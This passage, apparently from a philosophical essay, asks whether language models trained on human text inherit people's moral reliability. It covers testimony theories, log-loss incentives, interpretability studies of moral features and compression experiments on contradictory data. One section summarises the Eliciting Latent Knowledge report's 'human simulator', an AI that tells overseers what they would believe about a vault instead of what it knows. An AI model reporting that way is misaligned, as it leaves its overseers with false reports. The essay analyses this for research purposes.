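Jones also considers the objection that his view lets people launder justification. Suppose a woman tells a friend, without any good reason to believe it, that eating shellfish is wrong. The friend repeats it, and eventually somebody tells it back to her. On Jones's view, she is now justified in believing something she made up. He answers that other theories have the same problem. Coherentists, for example, think beliefs are justified when they fit together, so on their view someone with two conflicting beliefs could become justified by dropping one at random.

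Even if his rivals are no better off, this round trip does not make the woman's belief more likely to be true. Language models could make such round trips much more common. She might post her opinion online and hear it a year later from a chatbot trained on her post and other people's copies of it. She would probably take this as confirmation, although she and the chatbot had no more evidence than she started with.

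### A model's warrant and its user's

Stella gives her students knowledge that she lacks. So whether a model has warranted moral beliefs is a separate question from whether a person gains warrant by relying on it.

| View | Does the model have warranted moral beliefs? | Does a person who relies on it gain warrant? |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission view | Only if it has beliefs and the people it learned from had knowledge | Only if the model knows, or merely relays the words of someone who does |
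| Transmission along a chain | As above | Only if somebody earlier in the chain knew |
| Lackey's view | Only if it has beliefs, but the user's warrant doesn't depend on this | Yes, if its statements are reliable and the person has some reason to trust it |
| Goldman's view | If it has beliefs, its inputs were justified and its training was conditionally reliable | Knowledge requires a sound process all the way back |
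| Jones's view | If it has beliefs and the text it learned from counts as testimony | Some justification, if its output counts as testimony; knowledge also needs a reliable source |

Every entry in the middle column requires the model to have beliefs, since knowledge involves belief, and philosophers disagree about whether language models believe anything. Even a model with beliefs might resemble Quinn, another of Lackey's characters, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Quinn is so infatuated with his friend Kevin that he believes everything Kevin says. When Kevin truthfully says he is moving to Brooklyn, Quinn believes him but doesn't seem to know it, because he would have believed it however strong the evidence that Kevin was lying. Imitation training similarly teaches a model to say whatever its corpus contains often enough. The model isn't quite as uncritical as Quinn,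 because it will give a low probability to a stray claim that conflicts with the rest of the corpus. But if the whole corpus contained the same moral mistake, there would be no conflicting claims to lower that mistake's probability.

If Lackey is right, a person could learn moral truths from a model that has no beliefs. Stella is the closest human parallel, since she too reports what others have found without believing it. The main difference is that Stella chooses her books for the evidence behind them and would reject a creationist textbook. A model in imitation training learns from whatever text it receives, so only the developers who assemble the corpus can make that kind of choice.

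Robert Audi raises a worry about Stella that is stronger for language models. If she would teach whatever her school required, true or false, then students who rely on her word alone don't gain knowledge. If they have reason to think that the school requires only true things, they can know what she tells them, but then their knowledge doesn't come purely from testimony. Carter and Nickel answer that, in their physics example, Stella chooses for herself what to teach. A defender of language models can't give this answer, because different training would have produced different answers. But users need a good reason to think that the developers trained the model on mostly true moral text, not knowledge that comes purely from testimony.

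In another of Carter and Nickel's examples, an eight-year-old boy repeats a call centre's instructions to his father, who has lost his voice. The boy doesn't understand them, but his father uses them to fix the router. A defender of the transmission view can treat the boy as a kind of answering machine and say that the father learned from the call centre. This reply is harder to give when a language model answers a moral question, because usually no single person sent the message that the model passes on.

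Sebastian Kletzl defends the transmission view in another way. When Stella says that humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, he takes her to mean that the experts say so, and she does know that they do. If we read a model's answers this way, "euthanasia is sometimes permissible" would mean only that people say it is. The user would learn something about human opinion and would have to infer the moral fact from it herself. Carter and Nickel object that students who hear a science teacher state something without qualification will conclude that it is true, not merely that somebody thinks so. A chatbot that says without qualification that cruelty is wrong invites the same conclusion.

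Perhaps a model is more like a scientific instrument than a speaker. People can gain knowledge from instruments, but they usually have good reason to trust them. For example, someone has checked that a thermometer reads zero degrees Celsius in melting ice. Nobody has a comparable standard for checking a model's moral judgments.

### Whether moral testimony is a special case

So far we have treated "stealing is wrong" much like "Jupiter is the largest planet". Pessimists about moral testimony think there is something wrong with relying on another person's word about morality, even when relying on their word about planets would be fine. Optimists see no difference in principle. Lee, Robson and Sinclair credit the distinction between pessimists and optimists to Robert Hopkins and survey the pessimists' reasons in *Moral Testimony as Higher-Order Evidence*.

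An influential reason for pessimism about moral testimony is that it doesn't provide moral understanding. Lee and colleagues find this reason in work by Hopkins, Alison Hills and Sarah McGrath, and give the example of Karen, who believes that euthanasia is sometimes permissible solely because her partner thinks so. She may be right, but she can't say why it is permissible in some cases and not others. Pessimists more often see this as a moral failing than as a lack of knowledge. If Karen acts on her partner's word, she may do the right thing but not for the reasons that make it right, so her action lacks full moral worth. Other pessimists think that a moral judgement should come with the appropriate feelings, which are hard to acquire through testimony.

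None of this makes Karen's belief less likely to be true. If her partner is right about nine moral questions in ten, and Karen believes whatever her partner says, she is right about nine in ten too. An inherited link could therefore remain even if no understanding is passed on. Understanding might still matter when Karen meets a case she and her partner have never discussed, as it would for a model that had learned only verdicts.

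Some pessimists do claim that moral testimony doesn't pass on warrant the way other testimony does. In *Against epistemic pessimism about moral testimony*, McShane (2019) replies that all the major theories of testimony count against this claim. Some of these theories require the hearer to have positive reasons for thinking that the speaker is reliable, while others let her believe what she is told unless she has a reason for doubt. Both rules can apply to any subject, including morality. Jones takes the same side and cites Paulina Sliwa's work as a canonical defence of the claim that testimony can justify moral beliefs.

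McShane's argument is persuasive, but the same rule can be much harder to satisfy in some subjects than in others. If a friend often tells you she has a new pet, and you always find one when you visit, you have a positive reason to believe her next time. If she tells you that eating meat is wrong, you can't check by looking. So moral testimony could work like other testimony in principle, but hearers might rarely have the reasons they need to trust it.

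Even a pessimist might accept moral testimony as a reason to revise a judgement you already have, which Lee and colleagues distinguish from forming a judgement on someone's word. If you work out your share of a restaurant bill as £17.88, and the other nine diners all say £17.99, you should have less confidence in your arithmetic. Similarly, someone who sees nothing wrong with eating meat could become less sure on hearing that a thoughtful friend disagrees, without adopting the friend's view. Lee and colleagues argue that the usual reasons for pessimism don't rule this out, though they suspect that moral testimony should change people's minds in fewer circumstances than other testimony does. People could likewise use a language model as a prompt to check their own reasoning. But agreement among nine chatbots trained on much the same text would be much weaker evidence than agreement among nine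 diners who had each done the sum, because the chatbots' answers would be less independent.

### How to recognise a moral expert

People who know no meteorology can still identify good weather forecasters by comparing their forecasts with the weather. But they can check moral verdicts only against their own moral judgement, so they would tend to pick whoever agreed with them. The philosopher Michael Cholbi calls this the credentials problem, and McGrath has asked whether it should trouble moral realists.

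The credentials problem affects developers because they have to choose what a model learns from. If they want good medical text, they can prefer sources whose advice has been shown to help patients. They have no comparable test for moral text, but they still decide which books and websites to include, who will write the example answers and who will judge the model's replies. Each decision favours some people's moral testimony over other people's, even if the developers only meant to remove spam. A model that is supposed to work out which sources to trust on which subject has a similar problem, since it needs some sign in the text of who is right.

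Developers could partly test a writer's moral reliability by checking whether the writer gets the facts right, reasons consistently and has no personal stake in the answer. They could also ask people some easy moral questions and trust those who do well to answer the hard ones. But an educated slaveholder in 1780 might have given excellent answers about theft, promises and the care of children. Checking for a personal stake might have excluded him, but plenty of people who owned no slaves agreed with him about slavery. If the people who set the test share a moral mistake, the test will not detect it.

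The inheritance argument doesn't depend on finding moral experts. If people's moral statements are mostly true, a random sample of them will be mostly true too. The credentials problem only makes it hard for developers to deliberately select a more accurate set. But no corpus is a random sample of what people think, and poor selection could make it less accurate than a random sample would be. For instance, a developer who kept only confident, polished moral writing would get a worse corpus if the people who write that way are wrong more often than everyone else.

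## What a model learns by imitating moral text

A great deal of moral text isn't testimony, though developers who try to select good moral testimony for a corpus assume that it is. In *A Modest Proposal*, Jonathan Swift recommends that the Irish poor sell their babies as food, but he wrote it to shame the people who let the poor starve. Novelists write speeches in which murderers justify themselves. Historians quote slaveholders' defences of slavery to discuss them, and governments pay people to post praise for wars.

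A statement counts as moral testimony only if someone offers it as true. Swift's proposal and the murderer's speech don't meet this condition, but the paid posts do, because their writers present them as true, whatever they privately think. A corpus therefore mixes a lot of moral testimony, some of it insincere, with moral sentences that nobody was asserting.

Nothing in the training procedure labels text as sincere or insincere, but a model can often learn the difference because it helps with prediction. Swift's "A Modest Proposal" follows a paragraph on the price of infant flesh with mock statistics, which a real cookery book would not do. A model that responds to signs of irony will predict the essay better than one that doesn't. This works less well for propaganda, because people who write paid posts try to make them look sincere.

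A corpus also leaves out much of what people believe. Hardly anyone writes that it is wrong to push strangers down the stairs, while people argue at length about tipping. The amount of text on a moral question depends partly on how interesting people find the disagreement.

### Machines as speakers and hearers

Most theories of testimony deny that a machine can testify. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, traces this to three assumptions: a testifier must intend to tell someone something, be open to assessment as rational and responsible, and be something people can trust, not merely rely on. But people form beliefs by talking to machines. Freiman reports that a conversation with ChatGPT about immigration changed his views on affirmative action.

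Freiman's solution is a new concept, "AI-testimony". An output counts if it expresses a proposition, no other human is directly involved in producing and delivering it, and it strikes the hearer as similar to what a person would say. Bell (2026) objects in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* that this kind of definition doesn't tell anyone when to believe a machine. It may also exclude cases that matter. If a student generates several essays on Soviet media with language models and submits one as her own, her professor may see through the fraud and still learn something about the topic. But the essay might not count as AI-testimony because the student chose it.

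Bell proposes reasoning about an AI system as if it were a human testifier, while accepting that it isn't one. The philosopher Mary Hesse's work on scientific analogies provides a rule for when this is safe: the two must be alike in the features that give rise to the property we want to know about, and no known difference may interfere. For example, people choosing between two human experts look at their track records and biases. These features bear on whether an expert is likely to be right, so they should also help people choose between two AI systems. For moral questions, though, this method faces the credentials problem again.

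Freiman and Bell are interested in machines as speakers. During training, a model is more like a hearer, and we can adapt Bell's method to ask how close the likeness is. A human hearer learns from testimony partly by recognising that someone is making a claim. She can then ask whether that person is likely to know. But the training procedure applies the same kind of adjustment to a sincere verdict, a forged one and a copyright notice. This difference seems to weaken the analogy, so it would be misleading to say that a model has been told that cruelty is wrong.

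A model may be more like a historian who reads letters written to other people and treats them as evidence of what the writers thought. She can still form true beliefs about what they discussed if the writers were usually right and she adopts their opinions. The inheritance argument requires only this kind of reliability. Jones's view also requires testimony, because he holds that testimony itself justifies moral beliefs, and it isn't clear that a model has received any.

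### What prediction rewards

Developers usually use log loss to measure how well a model predicts text. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. It is 0 when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.

Suppose a corpus contains many sentences beginning "Reading your teenager's diary is", and 70% of them continue with "wrong" and 30% with "fine". The table shows the loss, calculated with natural logarithms, for several probabilities that a model might give to "wrong".

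| Probability given to "wrong" | Loss when the writer condemns it | Loss when the writer excuses it | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.36 | 1.20 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 4.61 | 1.39 |

The average loss for a probability q is −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q), which is lowest when q is 0.7. Suppose that reading the diary really is wrong, and that a model reflects this by giving "wrong" a probability of 99%. Its average loss would be more than twice that of a model that matched the proportions, and training would push it back towards 70%. Training would also push towards 70% if reading the diary were fine, because the loss depends on how opinion is divided and not on which opinion is right.

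The proportions vary with context. Suppose 60% of these sentences come from forums for teenagers, where 90% of writers condemn reading the diary, and 40% come from forums for parents, where only 40% do. The overall figure is still 70%, but a model that can tell the forums apart can predict 90% in one and 40% in the other, which lowers its average loss from 0.61 to 0.46. Training therefore rewards a model for learning who says what. In the earlier example of the nurse, the soldier and the farmer, a model did well by learning whom to trust on which subject, but prediction teaches it only what each of them would say.

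Researchers first studied this problem with factual questions. In 2021, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that many people would answer wrongly because of a common misconception. One of the questions is what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Larger models generally did worse because they are better at imitating text, including the misconceptions in it.

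Those models are now very old, and later work suggests that base models, which have been through only the first stage of training, can contain better answers than they give. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) describes Internal Coherence Maximization, a method that uses a base model to label a set of examples consistently without showing it any correct labels. The paper reports that on TruthfulQA, training a model on these labels can work as well as training it on the correct ones. The base model must have learned something that separates the truth about knuckles from the myth. This makes sense if models learn who says what, since doctors write differently from people repeating old wives' tales.

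However, someone did study knuckle-cracking, and the results affected what doctors wrote. If moral facts cause nothing, no group of writers formed its moral opinions by examining those facts.

### Two rules that fit the same answers

A model trained on people's answers to ten thousand moral questions could learn the rule "report what people judge" or the rule "report what is right". The two rules give the same answer when people are right, but when people are wrong, training penalises the right answer. The first rule therefore always fits the training data at least as well as the second, and collecting more answers from the same people won't change that.

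Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described a similar problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and can predict what the cameras will show. Its developers want it to answer questions such as "is the diamond still there?", and they train it on cases where people can tell the answer from the footage. The system could learn to report what it has worked out about the diamond, or it could become what the report calls a human simulator, which gives whatever answer a person watching the footage would give. Both would give the same answers in training, but if a thief stole the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera, the first would say the diamond was gone and the human simulator would say it was still there.

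The problem is worse for morality in one respect. A system that predicts events in the vault has a use for the fact that the diamond is gone, because the theft affects other things that it has to predict. The difficulty is to get it to report the fact. But a model has no such use for moral facts. Let T be the text people write, B their moral beliefs and F the moral facts. If the facts cause nothing, then

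P(T | B, F) = P(T | B).

In words, once you know what people believe, learning which of their beliefs are true doesn't help you predict what they will write.

What people write about iron's melting point also depends on what they believe, but the actual melting point affects what they write as well. If every textbook gave a figure 200 degrees too low, foundries that relied on it would have trouble melting their iron, and people would write about that. A model with the right figure could predict those complaints and the eventual correction. On the realist view we are assuming, the wrongness of an act never causes trouble of this kind, although the suffering that makes it wrong may.

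Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, use mathematics to show why predicting people's answers isn't enough for competence. A system that perfectly predicted how people answer mathematical questions would repeat their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller, so it wouldn't be competent at mathematics. In mathematics, we can discover this by checking the calculations.

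### Learning what moral facts depend on

The best reply in defense of the model is that learning about suffering helps it predict moral judgments. Moral facts may add nothing to a prediction once people's beliefs are known, but a model constantly has to predict what people would say about cases its corpus doesn't cover. For example, a corpus might contain many complaints about hens in cages and bears in small enclosures but nothing about octopuses. A model trained on it could still predict what people would say about keeping an octopus in a bucket if it had learned to connect condemnation with an animal's distress.

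If suffering is part of what makes such treatment wrong, the model has learned to respond to something that the moral fact depends on. Its verdict about the octopus would then be right for much the same reason as a person's. Third-factor accounts claim no more than this for people. The equation above shows that wrongness has no predictive value beyond people's beliefs, but suffering can have a lot of predictive value because it helps to explain those beliefs. So the equation doesn't show that a model is cut off from morality.

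Training a model to predict text rewards it for learning every feature that affects what people write. If writers are harsher about a theft when the thief is a foreigner, the thief's nationality helps predict what they will write, so the model will learn to use it, just as it learns to use the size of the victim's loss. The corpus may also contain essays arguing that nationality shouldn't matter, and the model will learn to predict those too. But the training doesn't reward it for using the essays to correct its verdicts on thieves.

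Text can also be wrong about suffering. Into the 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborn babies with little or no pain relief, partly because many doctors thought newborns barely felt pain. A model trained on medical text from that time would probably have predicted that this was acceptable. The same text might have recorded babies' racing hearts and other signs of distress, which could have led a careful reader to doubt the doctors' view, but imitating the doctors would not have required the model to reach that conclusion.

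Do models learn about suffering in a way that affects their moral answers? Researchers have looked for moral concepts in a model's activations, the patterns of numbers it computes as it processes text. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* used a psychological theory that divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The researchers gave 14 models about 200 short scenarios for each concern, plus some in which someone broke only a social convention. They averaged the activations for each kind of scenario and subtracted one average from another to get a direction in activation space for each concern.

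They then tested these directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern. In all seven base models, posts labelled with a given concern tended to score higher on that concern's direction than the comparison posts did, though in the weakest cases the difference was slight. The models had therefore learned the distinctions from predicting text, before any developer trained them to behave like assistants.

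A more detailed analysis, the most relevant to the suffering reply, used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In one chat model with eight billion parameters, the features most closely aligned with care fell into separate clusters, including one for physical suffering and one for emotional distress. So this model distinguishes at least two of the natural facts that plausibly make acts wrong.

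Finding a feature doesn't show that a model uses it. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, make this point about reading information out of activations in general, and recommend testing for use by changing the activations. *Tracing Moral Foundations* also did this, adding each direction to a model's activations or subtracting it while the model filled in a questionnaire about moral values. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and moral concern, the answers shifted steadily as expected when the researchers made the change larger.

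This shows not only that the models agree with people's verdicts, but also that something inside them helps to produce their answers. However, the researchers chose the directions using scenarios sorted into human categories, and checked them against human labels. A direction for care also marks what a passage is about, so it could respond to both a defence and a condemnation of torture, since both concern physical suffering. The results support the claim that models represent the natural basis of some moral facts, but they don't show that models give that basis the right weight.

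The way models organise moral concepts may also reflect writing habits more than anything deeper. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the activations of three small base models to distinguish moral sentences from matched neutral ones. The training data were 240 sentence pairs written by another language model, and each of six moral concerns (the usual five plus liberty) had its own probe. The probe directions for the six concerns overlapped far more than those for a matched set of non-moral concepts, with an average cosine of 0.26 against 0.013, so the models seem to represent the moral concerns as related.

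Psychologists group care with fairness and liberty, and sanctity with loyalty and authority. The probes gave no sign of this grouping, and the most consistent pairing was care with sanctity. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the structure reflects statistics of the corpus. But the test for the psychologists' grouping could not have reached the usual level of significance, because there are only ten ways to split six concerns into two groups of three. The study also measures only how a model's concepts relate to one another, not whether its verdicts agree with people's, let alone with moral facts.

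### What tests of agreement measure

Most studies of the moral competence of language models test the models' verdicts. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 such studies from 2020 to 2025 and found that all but one did so. Fifty-two compared the verdicts with a reference standard, such as the answers of a crowd or of experts, while only ten assessed whether a verdict was reasonable. Fewer than half required the models to justify their answers.

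Snoswell and colleagues think that matching verdicts is a poor test, partly because reasonable people can disagree about a moral question, in which case there may be no single correct answer to match. A realist who thinks there is always a correct answer may still distrust these tests, since the answer key records what somebody believed. Snoswell and colleagues also point out that nearly all the papers present scenarios in which someone has already picked out the morally relevant details, unlike in real situations. And because 66 of the papers use fixed sets of questions, newer models may have seen the questions during training.

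Alizadeh and colleagues used a method called Internal Coherence Maximization to find a model's verdicts without human labels. The method starts with a few random labels, then repeatedly proposes and revises labels. It favours sets in which the model can predict each label from all the others and no labels contradict one another. They applied it to four base models and 2,024 yes-or-no items from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million moral judgments by crowdworkers.

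For every model, the labels matched the crowd's at least 81% of the time, though one had done barely better than chance when simply asked. On another set of questions, the method raised one model's score on everyday morality from 67% to 96%, but raised its score on judging which of two experiences is more pleasant only from 49% to 60%. Alizadeh and colleagues take their results to suggest that base models have latent capacities for moral reasoning.

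The scores measure agreement with crowdworkers. The second set also excludes ambiguous items, so it mostly contains questions on which people already agreed. The method is unsupervised only in the sense that nobody supplies labels while it runs, since the model has already trained on an enormous amount of human moral opinion. The study does show that this opinion forms a pattern coherent enough to recover without an answer key, but a coherent pattern of opinion can still be false. Applied to a model trained on the Transarcturian library, the method would presumably label entering the forbidden regions as wrong, because the aliens' writings are consistent on that point too.

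*Tracing Moral Foundations* cites a 2025 study by Dillion and colleagues, *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, as evidence that people can find models' moral justifications and advice as good as those of professional ethicists, or better. As its title indicates, the study concerns perceived expertise, so a model would do well in it whether it gave excellent advice or expressed popular opinions gracefully.

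Kilov and colleagues asked raters for more specific judgements. They gave 12 published scenarios to six models from 2024 and early 2025 and to a group of non-philosophers. They kept the best human response to each scenario, and 590 raters then compared pairs of responses on five points, such as which one better identified the morally important features and which one weighed them better. Raters significantly preferred GPT-4o's responses to the human ones on four of the five points, and no model did significantly worse than people on any of them. The advantages were modest. The largest one reported for GPT-4o implies that a rater would prefer its response to the human one about 58% of the time.

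In a second experiment, Kilov and colleagues wrote new scenarios that hid the relevant features among irrelevant details. Several of the models did significantly worse than people at finding those features. Newer models might do better, but the reversal suggests that the models did well in the first experiment partly because its scenarios made the relevant features easy to find. This matters for the suffering reply, because a model that responds to suffering when a scenario draws attention to it may still miss it in a long report about something else. Both experiments assess the quality of reasoning, which is better than only checking whether verdicts match. But people still judge that quality, so a mistake that the raters share with the writers of the corpus would not lower a model's rating.

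### Whether a model needs causal contact with moral facts

Some philosophers would say this testing is irrelevant because a language model could not track moral facts even in principle. Dogkas (2026), in *Trustworthy AI and Mechanical Expressivism*, calls such tracking "a metaphysical impossibility". He takes a requirement from the moral realist Richard Boyd and applies it to any agent, "whether human or artificial". An agent makes a genuine moral judgement only if its thinking is causally connected to the moral facts and regulated by them. Dogkas argues that a language model has no such connection because it only manipulates symbols according to their statistical relations.

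But on the realism assumed here, people have no causal contact with moral facts either, so Dogkas's requirement would rule out human moral knowledge as well as the model's. Anyone who accepts that people's moral beliefs are linked to those facts must require something weaker than causal contact, and a model might meet that weaker requirement too, by learning from people's text.

Boyd himself can keep the requirement, because he is a naturalist who thinks moral properties have effects. But on his view, it is less clear that a model would fail the requirement. A historian who has never left Canada is causally connected to Julius Caesar through a long series of documents. If the moral facts affected people, and people wrote the corpus, a model is connected to those facts in the same indirect way. Dogkas would need to explain why the connection reaches the text but not the model trained on it.

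He also cites John Searle's view that manipulating symbols is not enough to understand them, and argues that a moral agent must be able to grasp the reasons that make an act wrong. These arguments may well show that a model doesn't understand morality or isn't a moral agent. But its verdicts could still be reliable, as Karen's were when she took her partner's word about euthanasia.

How a model was trained does not settle what it can do. Millière and Buckner describe a "redescription fallacy", the inference that a model only predicts tokens because developers trained it to predict tokens. They think that answering questions about a model's capacities often requires studying the trained model. If a feature for physical suffering helps to produce a model's moral answers, then "statistical relations between symbols" is an incomplete description of how the model produces them, even though it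 learned the feature from text.

Dogkas proposes that a model's moral statements express the attitudes of the people who wrote its corpus, while the model has no attitudes of its own. He calls this mechanical expressivism, after the view of A. J. Ayer and others that people who call something wrong are expressing disapproval, not stating a fact. On Ayer's view, human moral statements don't track moral facts any more than a model's do, and the remaining difference is that people feel the disapproval. Even if Dogkas is right about that difference, a realist can reply that human disapproval of cruelty is linked to the suffering that makes cruelty wrong. A model that expresses disapproval where people would feel it would condemn the same cases of cruelty.

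## Whether compressing moral text removes its errors

A corpus is usually far too big for a language model to memorise, so the model has to compress it. This could support the argument that models inherit human moral reliability. If people's moral mistakes are harder to compress than their correct judgments, a model might keep the correct judgments and lose many of the mistakes.

A model that predicts text can also be used to compress it. Morse code gives E a single dot and Q four symbols because E is much more common in English. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) describes how arithmetic coding applies the same idea to a predictor's probabilities. The encoder divides the interval from 0 to 1 into slices, one for each possible next token, with each slice as wide as that token's probability. It keeps the slice for the token that actually comes next, divides that slice in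 the same way, and repeats this until the text ends. Anyone with the same predictor can then recover the whole text from any number in the final slice. Picking out a wide slice takes fewer digits than picking out a narrow one, so text to which the predictor gave a higher probability gets a shorter code.

A token with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to encode, which is one bit for a probability of 1/2 and ten bits for 1/1,024. This length is the token's log loss in different units. Since a lower log loss means a shorter code, *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) says that current training has a "maximum-compression objective".

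However, anyone who wants to decode the text also needs the predictor. The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, counts both:

L(M) + L(D|M),

where L(M) is the length of the model's description and L(D|M) is the length of the data's code, given the model. A table of the products of all pairs of three-digit numbers has 810,000 entries, but instructions for long multiplication fit on a page. If the table contains a thousand misprints, a short and exact description of it would be the instructions plus a list of the misprints. A learner with no room for the list would give the right product every time. Ordinary training doesn't count the size of the model, but a model with a limited number of parameters faces a similar trade-off.

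### The web of truth

We can set out the hopeful argument like this:

1. Training rewards a model for compressing its corpus.
2. Claims that follow from one another compress better than unconnected claims.
3. True claims are connected, and false claims mostly aren't.
4. So training favours true claims over false ones.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, suggested something close to premise 3 in a 2024 interview. *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (Queloz 2025) quotes him as saying that there is a "relatively simple web of truth" in the world and that lies don't fit into it.

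Queloz points out that this requires coherence as well as consistency. Claims are consistent if they don't contradict each other, even if they are unrelated. They are coherent if they also support each other, so that you can work out some from the rest. Queloz borrows an example from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, in which a three-by-three grid contains a single cross. If you know that the cross is in the middle row, but not in that row's right-hand square, you can tell that it isn't in the right-hand column. A model could in principle use such connections to fill gaps in its corpus and correct mistakes.

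False claims can also support each other, though. Queloz imagines a detective whose witnesses have agreed on a false story. Their story is consistent, but Queloz expects it to contradict something the detective establishes in another way. A model in training can't look for more evidence, so whether it learns that such a story is false depends on what else is in its corpus.

### A test with contradictory mathematics

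In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested what happens when a corpus contradicts itself. The main corpora each contained 5,000 mathematics problems, with one correct and one incorrect solution to each. In one version, the mistakes were random, such as simplifying 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In another, all the incorrect solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule, such as expanding a(b + c) to ab + c. Krestnikov trained small transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models, from scratch on each version.

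Krestnikov added up the probabilities a model gave to the correct solution and to every incorrect one the error generator could have produced (about 12 per problem for the random errors). The model's score was the correct solution's share of that total. A model that copied the frequencies in the corpus would score 50%.

| Model size (parameters) | Correct share against random errors | Correct share against one false rule |
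|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% |

Only the largest model gave the correct solutions more than their share of probability, and only against random errors. Small models also assign some probability to incorrect solutions that never appeared in the corpus, so their very low scores don't show that they favoured mistakes. On a second corpus, the advantage appeared in models with at least 12 million parameters. The scores in the last column fall below 50% mainly because the false rule's solutions were slightly shorter, and shorter strings tend to get more probability. When Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length, the largest model scored 49.3%.

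Even at 59%, the model put 41% of the probability on mistakes. It also predicted its corpus slightly less well than it could have. Half the solutions in the corpus were wrong, so a perfect predictor would have scored 50%, and the difference adds about 0.02 bits per problem to the model's loss. This is a problem for the hopeful argument, because the training objective doesn't reward the extra nine points. They presumably arise because the model learned the rules of algebra more easily than it memorised thousands of unrelated mistakes.

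Most earlier studies of contradictory data compared the correct answer with a single wrong one. Krestnikov's largest model looks much better on that test, favouring the correct solution in 87.4% of pairs. But suppose a model assigns a probability of 50% to the correct solution and 5% to each of ten incorrect ones. The correct solution wins every comparison, even though the model has only copied the frequencies in its training data. Krestnikov found that pairwise tests exaggerated the effect three- to fourfold, and withdrew several claims from the first version of the preprint.

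One of those claims was that the correct solution's share rises when the false system takes more information to describe. Krestnikov tested this with false rules that required a model to store 1, 4, 16 or 64 arbitrary numbers. At 86 million parameters, the correct solution's share was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3% respectively, so it didn't rise with the length of the rule. Krestnikov now treats compression as the motivation for the experiments, not as a mechanism that the experiments established. The 55.6% is also an exception to the main finding, because the simplest rule was perfectly consistent and the correct solution's share was still above 50%.

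Another experiment suggests that the key factor is whether a model can predict the mistake. In some versions, each wrong answer was off by one of ten fixed amounts, and digits in the problem determined which one. If a certain number ended in 3, for instance, the answer might always be 7 too high. Krestnikov tested models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters on new problems.

| What determined the wrong answer | Correct answer's share |
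|---|---|
| Chance | 54.5–56.8% |
| A formula that the models failed to learn | 53.2–56.1% |
| One false rule for every problem of a type | 49.3–50.7% |
| The last digits of two or three numbers (two smallest models only) | 47.6–49.2% |
| The last digit of one number | 43.1–44.7% |

In this experiment, the correct answers did better than their frequency only when the models couldn't predict the mistakes. In the last row, the correct answer still had 64% to 72% of the probability when compared only with the wrong answer that the digit picked out. Other wrong answers brought its share below 50%, so the row doesn't show that the models preferred false answers. Krestnikov can't say whether the models moved towards the false system or merely became less sure of the right answer.

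Consistent falsehoods also survived in ordinary prose. When Krestnikov replaced names throughout Wikipedia paragraphs, so that every "France" became "Japan", the models favoured the true version in slightly under half of pairs. The pairwise test is fair here because each paragraph had only one false version.

This is a single-author preprint that doesn't address morality. Its largest models are tiny compared with commercial ones, about which Krestnikov makes no claims. But the preprint undermines the general form of premise 3, because it shows that models can learn false claims as readily as true ones if the false claims follow a rule.

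### Scattered and shared moral mistakes

Moral mistakes can follow a rule too. Suppose a corpus contains verdicts on 10,000 thefts, all of them morally wrong, and 1,000 of the verdicts mistakenly excuse the thief. If these mistakes have nothing in common, because one writer misread the story and another was feeling generous, we can call them scattered error. Recording which verdicts are mistaken would then take about 4,690 bits.

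Now suppose the writers excused exactly those thefts whose victims were foreigners. This is shared error, in which many people go wrong in the same direction for the same reason. If the text mentions the victims' nationality, a learner can capture the error by adding "unless the victim is a foreigner" to the rule "theft is wrong", which takes 256 bits at eight bits per character. A learner with limited space would therefore drop the careless mistakes and keep the prejudice.

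The prejudice works like the last digit in Krestnikov's experiment, because a visible feature of the case determines the mistake. If Skarsaune is right that evolution inclined people to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group, some of the most widespread human moral errors are of this kind.

Models show systematic biases in their moral judgments. *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (2026) varied features such as grammatical person and gender in otherwise matching sentences and asked models whether the situations described were fair. The biases were consistent across all model families tested. At one extreme, the best-performing model was 19.6% more likely to call a sentence fair when it described one non-binary person in the third person. Such a bias could come from the corpus or from later training, but scattered errors would not produce the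 same pattern in every family.

Scattered errors also do more harm in morality than in mathematics. People can get a sum wrong in countless ways, so a model trained on their answers assigns little probability to any one wrong answer. But a yes-or-no question such as "was it wrong?" has only one wrong answer, so every careless mistake makes the model more likely to give that answer.

Ideologies are even harder to remove by compression, because their claims support one another. Before the Civil War, defenders of slavery in the American South claimed that Black people couldn't govern themselves, that they therefore needed masters, that good masters looked after them, that the Bible approved and that freedom would ruin them. They also explained away contrary evidence. In 1851 the physician Samuel Cartwright proposed that enslaved people who ran away had a disease, which he called drapetomania.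 Several Southern states made it a crime to teach enslaved people to read, and defenders of slavery could then cite enslaved people's illiteracy as proof that they were incapable.

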